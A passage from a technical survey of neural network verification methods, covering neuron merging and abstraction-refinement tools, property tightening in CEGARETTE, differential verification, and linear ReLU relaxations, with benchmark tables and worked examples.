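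NARv estimates the loss from freezing a neuron and from merging it, then chooses the operation with the smaller loss. It starts with the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint, on the assumption that small values contribute little to the output. The estimated loss from freezing is half the width of the range. To estimate the loss from merging two neurons, NARv multiplies the relative change in each neuron's incoming weights by the midpoint of that neuron's range, then adds the two results. If both inputs in the example lie in [0, 1], the midpoints are 1 for v₁ and 3 for v₂. The estimated loss is then 1 for freezing v₁ and about 2.4 for merging it with v₂, so NARv freezes v₁. Like the guided version of CEGAR-NN, it stops once a sample input violates the property.

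### Undoing steps in a safe order

After a false alarm, NARv can split merged neurons and restore frozen ones, but only in certain orders. Liu and colleagues show that the order of merges affects the resulting network when the merges take place in neighbouring layers. Elboher and colleagues describe the merged network as depending only on which neurons are grouped together, which is true for merges within one layer.

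For example, let A and B be neurons in one layer and C and D neurons in the next, all increasing. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 3, and the other two are 0. If C and D merge first, A and B each have a weight of 3 to the merged neuron, and merging A and B then adds these to make 6. If A and B merge first, the merged neuron has a weight of 3 to each of C and D, and merging C and D then takes the larger, which is 3. The final weight therefore depends on the order of the merges, even when the groups are the same.

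When freezing neurons, NARv saves time by computing the neurons' ranges only once, on the original network. However, a merge in an earlier layer can push later values above these ranges. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is still sound if one treats all the freezes as having come first, starting from the last layer. NARv then has to undo them in a matching order.

NARv tracks this with a dependency graph, in which an arrow leads from each step to the steps it relies on. It may undo a step only if no remaining step relies on that step. If C and D merged before A and B, for instance, it must separate A and B first. Each undo gives a network whose output is no higher than the previous network's and no lower than the original's. NARv undoes the permitted step that seems likely to remove the most error at the false alarm. It repeats this until the false alarm is gone, and only then calls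 the verifier again.

### What NARv gained

Liu and colleagues tested NARv on robustness queries with two complete verifiers, Marabou and Planet. One network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They posed 25 queries at each radius, with a ten-hour limit per query. The table compares Marabou alone with NARv using Marabou.

| Radius | Solved by Marabou | Solved by NARv | Mean time, Marabou (s) | Mean time, NARv (s) |
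|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 | 972 |
| 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 | 2,458 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 | 8,057 |

At a radius of 0.02, where Marabou needs only a minute, NARv is 65 per cent slower. At 0.05, NARv solves 20 queries and Marabou solves 7. The mean times appear to include each timeout as ten hours, so they understate the difference in speed on the harder queries.

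With Planet, NARv cut the mean time by 54 to 78 per cent, but Planet alone already solved all 25 queries at every radius. At a radius of 0.05, Planet alone took 1,276 seconds on average, while NARv with Marabou took 8,057. On this network, switching from Marabou to Planet helped more than merging did.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the two verifiers reversed. The test used a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons and 48 queries at radii from 0.001 to 0.004. NARv raised the number of queries solved from 16 to 34 with Marabou and from 1 to 21 with Planet. At each of the two largest radii, Marabou alone solved none of the 12 queries, while NARv with Marabou solved 7 and timed out on 5. If timeouts count as ten hours, the mean times imply that those 7 took six or seven minutes on average, so merging seems to have either solved a query quickly or timed out.

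Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each radius. Both tools used Marabou, with a limit of one hour. At a radius of 0.01, they performed almost equally well. At 0.04, NARv solved 886 queries, while the guided version of CEGAR-NN solved 327 and the saturated version 233. On the queries that the tools solved at this radius, the final networks averaged 229 hidden neurons in NARv, 884 in guided CEGAR-NN and 684 in saturated CEGAR-NN, compared with 300 in each original network.

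The guided version did better than saturation. Elboher and colleagues had found the reverse, with different queries and a 20-hour limit. A shorter limit may favour a starting point that needs fewer rounds. The comparison has no results for plain Marabou, so although it shows that NARv merges better than CEGAR-NN, we can't tell from it whether merging helped on these queries.

### When merging pays

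For a rough estimate of the total time, suppose each round takes r times as long as the one before. All the rounds together then take less than r/(r − 1) times as long as the last one. The total is less than twice the last round if r is 2, but can be almost 11 times as long if r is 1.1. Early rounds therefore add little time when the networks quickly become harder to verify, but a lot when each split changes little. NARv avoids many small rounds by refining until the false alarm disappears.

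Even when the early rounds are quick, merging saves time only if the last merged network is much easier to verify than the original. This is most likely for an UNSAT query that would take the verifier hours and covers a region where the network is safe by a comfortable margin. On an easy query there is little time to save. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NARv may not help there, and suggest trying a fast bounding method before merging.

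SAT queries also gain less because the verifier may return a false alarm, even though any real violation is also a violation in every merged network. Each false alarm means another round, and the loop can end only when the verifier happens to return a real violation. That may not occur until the network is close to its original size. Running an attack first, as described earlier, avoids many of these rounds. For UNSAT queries, Cohen and colleagues' CEGARETTE can sometimes tighten the property instead of splitting a neuron.

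### Keeping deductions between rounds

In CEGAR-NN, the verifier starts each round from scratch, even though successive networks differ by only one split neuron. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some of the verifier's conclusions in later rounds. Their tool, AR⁴, builds on Marabou's search method, which splits the problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off and discards a case once it has shown that the case contains no violation.

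Suppose Marabou finds that the merged network has no violation with the increasing neuron v on, and AR⁴ then splits v into v₁ and v₂. If the refined network had a violation with v₁ and v₂ both on, the merged network at the same input would have v on and an output at least as high. Marabou has already ruled that out, so AR⁴ stores the clause "v₁ is off or v₂ is off". If the next search assumes that v₁ is on, it can immediately set v₂ to off and skip the case where both are on.

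The argument supports a stronger clause. The weighted sum of v is at least as large as that of either merged neuron, so v is on whenever one of them is. A violation with only v₁ on is therefore also impossible, and the tool could set both merged neurons to off.

A stored clause applies only if Marabou has made the same assumptions in both searches about the other neurons in the same layer and in earlier layers. Marabou must also have already set every increasing neuron in the later layers to on and every decreasing neuron to off. This second condition is demanding and probably limits how often the clauses are useful.

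Elboher, Cohen and Katz compared AR⁴ with ordinary CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a two-hour limit. AR⁴ timed out on 102 queries and ordinary CEGAR-NN on 125. AR⁴ solved 28 queries that the ordinary version did not, but failed to solve 5 that the ordinary version did. AR⁴ was more than five seconds faster on 188 queries and more than five seconds slower on 119.

The average number of search states fell by 21.5 per cent, from 7.2 to 5.6. With so few states per query, there was little earlier work to reuse. Keeping and applying the clauses took 82 of the average query's 885 seconds. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN and NARv can work with an unmodified one.

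### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

Image classifiers are often convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it, and all the neurons in the layer use the same weights. The max-pooling layers that usually follow keep the largest value in each patch. Many verifiers turn such a network into an ordinary one with a separate weight for every connection, which makes it much larger.

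Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, take advantage of the small patches by cutting connections instead of merging neurons. Their tool, CNN-Abs, computes a range for every neuron in one layer, usually the last convolutional or max-pooling layer before the fully connected ones. It then removes the connections into these neurons and treats each one as a new input that can take any value in its range. Earlier neurons that no longer have a path to the output drop out of the query.

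This over-approximates the network because the new inputs can take combinations of values that no real image produces. In an example by Ostrovsky and colleagues, the output is always 0 for inputs in [−1, 1], but cutting the connection into one neuron lets the output reach 2. The abstract query is still enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but not that it stays below 1.

To refine the network, CNN-Abs reconnects one or more of the cut neurons. Each reconnected neuron brings back only the earlier neurons in its own patch, the neurons in their patches, and so on, in a cone back to the image. In a fully connected network, reconnecting a single neuron would bring back every earlier layer in full, so the method would save very little.

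Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five ways to decide which neurons to reconnect first. One favours neurons near the centre of the image, and the others use the neurons' values on the image in question or on images from the test set. None uses the false alarm itself. The choice made little difference on 100 queries, and they selected the version that averages each neuron's value over test images of the same class.

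CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many queries as plain Marabou in a test of 900 robustness queries on three MNIST networks of 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, with a one-hour limit. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs's mean time was 84.3 per cent of Marabou's, and its median time was 75.4 per cent of Marabou's.

Almost all of the gain came from UNSAT queries, including 61 on which Marabou timed out. UNSAT queries usually ended after a few refinements, while the network was still small. On SAT queries the two tools took about the same time, and CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network. One likely reason is that once CNN-Abs cuts a complete layer, the image no longer affects the output of the abstract network. A false alarm then provides values for the cut neurons but no useful information about which image might produce them. Since queries tended to end either early or with the whole network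 restored, Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective.

### Merging by range in CORA

CEGAR-NN and NARv build a network whose output is never below the original's. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that computes the set of values each layer can produce, builds a reduced network whose output is a set containing the original output. It doesn't need to copy neurons or label them as increasing or decreasing.

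Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, observe that many neurons hardly vary over a small input region. For instance, sigmoid neurons level off at 0 and 1, and many in an image classifier have outputs close to one of these values. Their method groups neurons whose output ranges all lie within a chosen tolerance of the same value into a "merge bucket". It then deletes these neurons, multiplies each one's range by its outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's biases, which become intervals instead of single numbers.

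*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5. The reduced network replaces all three with an interval bias of [−0.55, −0.45] on the output, which is the range of their combined contribution.

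The deleted neurons' contribution on P always stays within this interval, so the reduced network covers every possible output. Merging loses nothing under interval bound propagation, which would have used the same ranges anyway. But CORA normally uses zonotopes, sets that record how neurons vary together, and merging loses the record of how the deleted neurons vary with the rest. A smaller tolerance reduces this loss but allows fewer merges.

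Because the ranges depend on P, a reduced network is generally valid only for the region that produced it. CORA therefore builds the network layer by layer during verification, automatically adjusting the tolerance to remove as many neurons as possible while the proof still succeeds. Ladner and Althoff report that the reduced network can have a fraction of the original neurons with only a small over-approximation, and that verification time falls to a similar degree. They contrast this with an earlier method that groups neurons by their behaviour on a dataset, which keeps 80 to 90 per cent of them when it has to guarantee an error bound. Their method also works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, and it can merge neighbouring pixels of similar value in convolutional networks.

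The 2025 paper proposes connecting CORA's reductions to Marabou. Marabou takes single numbers as biases, so the paper suggests either replacing each equation that has an interval bias with two inequalities or adding an extra input that ranges over the interval. Marabou could then search the reduced network for violations, and CORA could refine the network after a false alarm. The main purpose is to produce proofs that an independent program can check. The paper describes this as work in progress that still has to be implemented and tested.

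### Merging and faster verifiers

The measured gains of CEGAR-NN, NARv, AR⁴ and CNN-Abs all come from adding abstraction to Marabou or Planet, and Liu and colleagues left tests with verifiers based on bound propagation for later. The ACAS Xu results no longer give a practical reason to merge neurons, because queries on those networks once took Marabou hours but the best GPU tools now decide such queries within two minutes.

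On larger networks, the benefit of merging would depend on how a fast verifier spends its time. If it spends most of its time splitting cases, removing unstable neurons could still save a great deal, because each one can double the number of cases. If a single pass of bound propagation nearly settles the query, a smaller network speeds up that pass only roughly in proportion to the weights removed. The extra error from merging could then force the verifier to search through cases for a proof it would otherwise have found without searching.

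## Tightening the property to match the merged network

Splitting a merged neuron lowers the merged network's output towards the original's. The other option is to keep the merged network and raise c, the limit its output has to exceed to count as a violation. In the running example, the original network computes N(x) = 34x and the merged network computes N'(x) = 70x, so it overshoots by 36x, which is at least 720 for x between 20 and 21. If the merged output is 1,400, the original output is therefore at most 680. This is below the original limit of 800, but comparing the merged output with that limit still raises an alarm.

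Cohen and colleagues built this idea into the refinement loop and called the result CEGARETTE, for "CEGAR Enhanced by TighTEning". They released it in 2022 and published it in 2023.

### How far the limit can rise

Suppose N'(x) − N(x) is at least d for every x in P, where d is zero or more. If x is a real violation, then N(x) > c, and so

N'(x) ≥ N(x) + d > c + d.

Checking the merged network against y > c + d instead of y > c therefore still catches every real violation. If the verifier returns UNSAT for this query, the original query is UNSAT too. A larger d excludes more false alarms.

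The best possible d is the minimum of N'(x) − N(x) over P, but finding it exactly means searching both networks at once. CEGARETTE uses a cheaper value. It computes a lower limit l on the output of N' and an upper limit u on the output of N, both over the whole of P, and sets

d = max(0, l − u).

This is sound because N'(x) is never below l and N(x) is never above u, so the difference is at least l − u. If the two ranges overlap, l − u is negative or zero, and the tool leaves c unchanged.

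In the running example, interval bound propagation gives [1400, 1470] for N' and [680, 714] for N. So d = 1400 − 714 = 686, and the limit rises from 800 to 1486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1470, so the first round returns UNSAT. Without the change, the loop had to restore the original network to get the same answer.

When an alarm is false, CEGARETTE splits a neuron as CEGAR-NN does, then recomputes d for the new network and adds it to the original c. Keeping the old d would be unsound, because the refined network overshoots by less. With c = 700, for example, the first limit would be 1,386. If the tool kept that limit after restoring N, it would miss the real violation N(21) = 714.

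The loop still ends, because repeated splitting eventually restores N. At that point l can't be greater than u, because both are limits on the same function. So d is 0, the query is the original one, and the verifier's answer is final.

### CEGARETTE against CEGAR-NN

Cohen and colleagues compared the two tools on robustness queries, using Marabou as the verifier in both. The first benchmark checked 20 properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a two-hour limit per query.

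The second used three networks that classify MNIST digits, with accuracies between 95 and 97 per cent. They have 5, 6 and 15 hidden layers, containing 144, 320 and 224 neurons in total. The queries covered 30 randomly chosen images and seven radii from 0.001 to 0.1. For each image and radius, Cohen and colleagues first tried 10,000 random inputs and dropped the query if the network misclassified any of them. This removes queries with easily found violations, so most of the rest are probably UNSAT. Each query had a time limit of three days.

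In the table below, the last two columns count only queries that both tools finished.

| Networks | Tool | Finished | Timed out | Share finished | Faster | Fewer refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | CEGAR-NN | 397 | 501 | 44% | 272 | 73 |
| ACAS Xu | CEGARETTE | 851 | 49 | 95% | 115 | 2 |
| MNIST-1 | CEGAR-NN | 396 | 268 | 60% | 127 | 1 |
| MNIST-1 | CEGARETTE | 576 | 88 | 87% | 252 | 283 |
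| MNIST-2 | CEGAR-NN | 230 | 716 | 24% | 83 | 0 |
| MNIST-2 | CEGARETTE | 718 | 228 | 76% | 134 | 133 |
| MNIST-3 | CEGAR-NN | 595 | 101 | 85% | 195 | 6 |
| MNIST-3 | CEGARETTE | 529 | 167 | 76% | 263 | 51 |
| All | CEGAR-NN | 1,618 | 1,586 | 50% | 677 | 80 |
| All | CEGARETTE | 2,674 | 532 | 83% | 764 | 469 |

CEGARETTE finished 65 per cent more queries than CEGAR-NN overall, but the gain varied by network. On MNIST-3, the deepest network, it finished 66 fewer. On ACAS Xu it finished more than twice as many, but it was slower on most of the queries that both tools finished and rarely needed fewer refinements there. Almost all the reduction in refinements came from the MNIST networks.

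Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The printed total of CEGAR-NN's timeouts is 1,506, but the rows sum to 1,586, which is the figure in the table above. The text gives 653, 797 and 560 queries for the three MNIST networks, but the rows imply 664, 946 and 696. Neither discrepancy is large enough to explain a gap of more than a thousand finished queries.

The shares finished equal the decided fractions only if every answer was correct. Some answers may have been wrong, because Zhao and colleagues had found that the Marabou verifier inside CEGAR-NN returned wrong UNSAT answers.

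### What the raised limit can prove

To compute d, CEGARETTE needs an upper limit u on the output of the original network. If u is at most c, the property holds without further verification. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss what the tightened query adds to this comparison of u with c. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their rule.

Suppose d is positive, so that d = l − u, and suppose the verifier answers UNSAT for the tightened query. Then N'(x) ≤ c + l − u for every x in P. Since N'(x) is at least l, it follows that

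l ≤ c + l − u,

and therefore u ≤ c. The upper limit on N had already proved the property before the verifier started.

If u is greater than c, the new limit, c + l − u, is less than l. Every input in P then still violates the tightened query, so raising the limit excludes no false alarms. In the running example with c = 700, the limit rises to 1,386, but the merged network's output is at least 1,400 everywhere.

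The rule therefore excludes false alarms only on queries that u has already settled. This is true however the tool computes l and u, and also if it raises c by only part of d. Refinement doesn't help, because u depends only on N and P, so it stays the same in every round. The rule also can't exclude false alarms on a SAT query, because the network produces an output above c, so u always exceeds c.

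The tightened query can even fail where the direct comparison succeeds. To see when, we can rewrite the condition for an alarm, N'(x) > c + l − u, as

N'(x) − l > c − u.

The left side is how far the merged output rises above its lower limit, and the right side is how far u is below c. At c = 760, u is 760 − 714 = 46 below c, but the merged output rises by up to 70. CEGARETTE therefore raises a false alarm and has to split a neuron, although u = 714 is enough to prove the property. In this example, the tightened query proves the property only when c is at least 784, while the direct comparison proves it when c is at least 714.

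### Tighter bounds or a tighter property?

Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain over CEGAR-NN to changing the property, which they say reduces the number of false alarms. They argue this because the two tools use the same verifier and the same merging and splitting operations. But CEGARETTE also computes bounds on the original network, and according to the derivation, the proof comes entirely from these bounds.

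One of their own experiments supports this reading. They ran CEGARETTE on the ACAS Xu queries with three ways of computing l and u:

| Bounding method | Finished | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 397 | 463 |
| Symbolic bound tightening | 851 | 49 |
| DeepPoly | 833 | 67 |

Symbolic bound tightening and DeepPoly track how neurons depend on the inputs, so their bounds are usually much tighter than plain intervals. With intervals, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN, even though CEGARETTE was still applying its rule to the property. CEGARETTE finished another 454 queries only with tighter bounds.

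Cohen and colleagues attribute the poor result for intervals to loose bounds, which led to long series of false alarms and refinements. The derivation gives a more specific reason, which is that raising the limit excludes nothing when u is too loose to prove the property by itself. CEGARETTE then behaves much like CEGAR-NN. The two counts may match partly by coincidence, though, because the interval row covers only 860 of the 900 queries.

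The missing control is a version of CEGAR-NN that first computes u with symbolic bounds and stops if u ≤ c. If it also finished about 851 queries, the bounds would explain the result. The main part of this test, counting how often u ≤ c, would take little computing time because it needs only one pass of bound propagation per query. Cohen and colleagues say their code and benchmarks are publicly available.

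Running Marabou on the original networks would also help. Cohen and colleagues left this out because earlier work had shown that abstraction often beats direct verification. However, they took their 20 ACAS Xu properties from the evaluation by Elboher and colleagues, in which plain Marabou solved more robustness queries than CEGAR-NN. That evaluation's time limit was ten times as long, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, beating CEGAR-NN on these queries does not show that merging is worthwhile.

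The control might not account for the whole gain. If u settles a query, comparing u directly with c would finish it almost immediately, but Cohen and colleagues found that the two tools performed similarly at short time limits and CEGARETTE did better at longer ones. One possible reason is that CEGARETTE never makes this comparison, so it still has to wait for Marabou to prove that the merged network stays below the raised limit, which can take a long time. Another is that the additional bound computations helped Marabou in a way the paper does not describe.

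Chance probably affected the results too. Even when a new limit leaves the set of violating inputs unchanged, the verifier may return a different false alarm, which leads the tool to split a different neuron. Cohen and colleagues note that small changes to a query can greatly alter the search and its running time, and give MNIST-3 as an example. This could explain why CEGARETTE did worse on that network, but it could also explain some of its gains elsewhere.

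### Comparing the networks at the same input

CEGARETTE's rule is weak because l and u can come from different inputs. In the running example, N' is smallest at x = 20 and N is largest at x = 21, so the rule compares 1,400 with 714, a difference of 686. At any single input, N' exceeds N by 36x, which is at least 720.

At c = 760, raising c by 720 gives a limit of 1,480, which is above the merged network's maximum of 1,470, so the query is UNSAT. CEGARETTE's own rule raises c by only 686, which gives a limit of 1,446 and a false alarm. The direct comparison still does better than either, because 714 is well below 760. The table shows the smallest value of c for which each method proves this property.

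| Method | Smallest c |
|---|---|
| Merged network, property unchanged | 1,470 |
| Merged network, c raised by 686 | 784 |
| Merged network, c raised by 720 | 750 |
| Direct upper limit on N | 714 |

The pointwise minimum removes the part of the approximation error that occurs at every input. After the change, a safe input raises an alarm only if the rest of the error exceeds its safety margin:

(N'(x) − N(x)) − d > c − N(x).

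In the running example, the error is at most 756, so with d = 720 at most 36 remains. A merged network can therefore overshoot by a large amount and still be useful, as long as it overshoots by roughly the same amount everywhere in P.

Unlike the rule based on l and u, the pointwise rule can prove properties that do not follow from u alone. If M' is the maximum of N' over P, then N never exceeds M' − d on P. The verifier establishes M' by searching the smaller network, and a separate calculation gives d. M' − d may be lower than u, but it is never lower than the true maximum of N, so the pointwise rule can improve on u only when u is loose.

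A slightly larger example shows how. On the same region, from 20 to 21, let

N(x) = 3 · ReLU(10x) + 4 · ReLU(9x) − 60 · ReLU(x).

All three neurons are on, so N(x) = 30x + 36x − 60x = 6x, which is at most 126. Interval bound propagation combines the largest values of the first two neurons with the smallest value of the third, which gives u = 1386 − 1200 = 186. Merging the first two neurons gives N'(x) = 70x − 60x = 10x, which lies between 200 and 210.

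Let c be 150. The direct comparison fails because u is 186, which is greater than c. The merged network raises a false alarm because its output is at least 200. CEGARETTE's rule does not help either. The interval lower limit on N' is 1400 − 1260 = 140, which is less than u, so d is 0. But the two networks' outputs differ by 4x, which is at least 80, so c can be raised by 80 to 230. This is above the merged network's maximum of 210, so the property is proved.

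This improvement depends on using intervals for the direct bound. A method that kept each neuron as a function of x would find N(x) = 6x and the exact maximum of 126 without a merged network. In practice, the pointwise rule is worth trying only on queries where the tightest bounds on N that are practical to compute are still too loose, which usually means many neurons are unstable.

### Bounding the difference layer by layer

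To use the pointwise rule, a tool needs a guaranteed lower bound on N'(x) − N(x). Differential verification, a separate line of work, computes such bounds, usually to check that a compressed or retrained network still behaves like the original.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) starts from the same weakness. On the region from −1 to 1, the functions 2.1x and 2x have ranges [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2]. Subtracting one range from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1], but the true difference, 0.1x, has a range of only [−0.1, 0.1].

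CEGARETTE's l − u is exactly the lower end of the difference found by subtracting ranges. Paulsen and colleagues give an example in which they round the weights of a small two-input network to whole numbers. Subtracting the two output ranges gives a difference of [−25.76, 22.93], which they call "too large to be useful", while their own method gives [−0.53, 6.81].

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and computes a range for their difference, moving through both networks together. Suppose two paired neurons have values v and v', and their outgoing weights are a and a'. The difference between their contributions to the next layer is

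a'v' − av = a'(v' − v) + (a' − a)v.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Anything that is the same in both networks cancels out.

Pairing requires two networks of the same shape. A merged network has fewer neurons, but we can always write it in the original's shape by giving each original neuron its own copy of the merged neuron. In the running example, 7 · 10x becomes 3 · 10x + 4 · 10x. The merged network then differs from N only in the second input weight, which is 10 instead of 1. The first pair of neurons differs by 0 and the second by 9x, which has the range [180, 189]. Multiplying by the output weight of 4 gives [720, 756], and the lower end is exactly the 720 that the pointwise rule requires. If the next layer is merged as well, we have to divide its incoming weights among the copies, but any division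 that preserves the total works.

ReLUs make the calculation less exact. If both paired neurons are always on, their difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always off, it becomes 0. If both are unstable and the merged one always has the larger input, the lower limit on their difference drops to 0. The difference itself can often reach 0, because both neurons may be off at the same input in P.

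The lower limit on the difference between the two neurons' outputs can stay above zero if merging makes an unstable neuron always on. Suppose the original neuron's input has the range [−2, 3], and the merged neuron's input has the range [1, 6] and is always at least 3 higher than the original's. When the original neuron is on, the outputs differ by at least 3. When it is off, its output is zero, so the difference is the merged neuron's own value, which is at least 1. The lower limit is therefore 1.

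This suggests that the pointwise rule could help most when a merge turns unstable neurons into one that is always on, because this leaves the verifier fewer cases to check and lets c rise. Merging neurons that were always on keeps the lower limit high but saves little search, because a verifier does not have to split cases on them. Merging unstable neurons into another unstable neuron saves more search but usually leaves no guaranteed difference at that neuron.

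### Better limits on the difference

ReluDiff and its successors are much more effective than analysing the two networks separately. Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while none of the other tools they tested proved more than 413. When the limits are too loose, ReluDiff divides the input region. It compares the two networks' gradients to choose which input coordinate to divide, because a coordinate that strongly affects both outputs may barely affect their difference.

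They also gave the tools two identical networks and asked for a proof that the outputs agree. ReluDiff finished in less than a second. ReluVal, an earlier tool that analyses one network at a time, timed out after several hours.

At an unstable neuron, ReluDiff often has to replace a formula for the difference with a plain range. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses linear approximations instead, so the limits still depend on the input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) do something similar with zonotopes in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Their tool, VeryDiff, maintains one zonotope for each network's values and a third for the difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.

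VeryDiff requires the two networks to have the same number of layers, which merging does not change. A layer with fewer neurons than its partner can be padded with zeros, but copying the merged neurons may give tighter limits. On the running example, plain interval arithmetic with padding gives a lower limit of 716 instead of 720, because padding compares the second original neuron with one that is always zero.

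In principle, limits that depend on the input can tighten the property further. Teuber and colleagues prove that their zonotope contains the difference for each input, so it provides a lower limit d(x) that is a linear function of x. A verifier that accepts constraints linking inputs and outputs could then check N'(x) > c + d(x) instead of using one constant for the whole region. In the running example, d(x) = 36x, and the condition 70x > c + 36x simplifies to the original query, 34x > c. No error remains, even though the merged network has only one hidden neuron.

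It is less clear how well these methods would work on large merged networks. Raising c requires a numerical limit on the difference between two networks' outputs. On the task of proving such a limit, Teuber and colleagues measured median speedups of more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, the median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300 times. Tracking the difference did not help with proving that two networks always choose the same class.

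But those speedups come from pairs of networks with similar weights. *SimCert* (2026), which deals with compressed networks, also attributes the tighter limits to small weight differences. Heavy merging can change weights a lot. Even in the running example, one input weight rises from 1 to 10. The limits are therefore likely to be tightest after light merging, which leaves a larger network for the verifier to search.

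More recently, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same approach to compare two runs of a single network. It applies the approach to global robustness, which concerns pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in a region. Both runs use the same weights, so the conditions are much more favourable than for a merged network. Cohen and colleagues list other ways of tightening the property as future work, and bounding the difference directly is an obvious candidate. A fair test would first compare u with c, then count only the queries that this comparison leaves open.

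### When the smaller network can err either way

Raising c is possible because a merged network's output is never lower than the original's. A pruned network, which has had some of its weights removed, can give an output higher or lower than the original's, so a proof about it carries over to the original only if it leaves room for error.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) calculates how much to tighten the property. If every output of the pruned network is within τ of the original's, the difference between the two class scores in a robustness query can be off by up to 2τ. The method therefore certifies the original network only if the correct class leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network throughout the input region.

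For a query with the unwanted output y > c, this means lowering c by 2τ instead of raising it, which makes the property harder to prove. But the pruned network can then also be used to show that the original is unsafe. If some input puts the rival class ahead by more than 2τ in the pruned network, the rival must also be ahead in the original. Results between these two thresholds leave the query undecided.

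The formula for τ uses the sizes of the weights to determine how much each layer can magnify an error. This is quick to compute but ignores errors that cancel out. A tighter τ would leave fewer queries undecided, so lock-step bounds on the difference could also help here.

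## Tightening neuron bounds and relaxations

CEGARETTE finished more than twice as many ACAS Xu queries with symbolic bounds as with intervals. Tighter bounds can also settle a query without merging neurons. Bounding methods range from intervals, which are the loosest, to constraints that relate several neurons, which are among the tightest but take much longer to compute.

A small network shows what most of the steps add. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and it computes y = a + b, where

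- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum of y is 2. If both neurons are on, y is 2x₁, and if only one is on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2. Let Q be y > 2.5, so that the query is UNSAT with a margin of at least 0.5.

Interval bound propagation gives both ReLUs the input range [−2, 2] and the output range [0, 2], so its upper bound on y is 4. Reaching 4 would require x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to both equal 2 at the same input, which means x₁ = 2.

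### Keeping neurons as functions of the inputs

Symbolic bounds avoid such combinations by writing each neuron's value as a linear expression in the inputs. These expressions are exact if every ReLU is always on or always off, as in the altered network that computes 30x − 4x = 26x.

No single linear expression describes an unstable neuron, so the simplest symbolic methods go back to plain numbers and record only that the neuron's output lies between 0 and its upper limit. Both neurons in the a + b example are unstable, so these methods give 4, the same as intervals.

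Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the inputs by placing one line above the ReLU and one below it. If the input z has the range [l, u], with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

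The upper limit on y is therefore 3. The improvement over 4 comes from x₂, which cancels.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To find an upper limit on the output, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer. The verifier repeats this step until only the inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its interval gives the higher total.

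*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that many verifiers differ mainly in the lines they use to bound each activation function. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify make the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction and get tighter results. None of these methods needs a linear-programming solver, so they work on quite large networks. But each layer's lines depend on the ranges of its neurons' inputs, and finding those ranges takes a separate backward pass for each layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

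### Why early ranges matter

A ReLU's output is never below 0 or below z. These two lower bounds and the upper line enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −lu/2, and it is tallest at z = 0, where the upper line is −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU. The area and maximum height both shrink when either end of the range moves towards zero, and narrowing the range gives a triangle that fits inside the old one. If the range no longer crosses zero, the triangle collapses to a line segment and the relaxation is exact.

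Suppose the example had a second hidden layer with one neuron, ReLU(a + b − 2). This neuron is always off, because a + b never exceeds 2. The table shows how its triangle depends on the upper limit for a + b.

| Upper limit on a + b | Input range of the new neuron | Height at zero | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | [−2, 1] | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | [−2, 0] | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the limit from 4 to 3 halves the area, and lowering it to 2 makes the neuron stable. A smaller triangle gives the next layer a narrower range, so extra computing time probably helps more in early layers than in late ones.

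### Choosing the slope of the lower line

A natural way to choose α is to minimize the area between the two lines. The area is (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2, so the best slope is 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 if it extends further below. CROWN and DeepPoly choose each neuron's slope this way.

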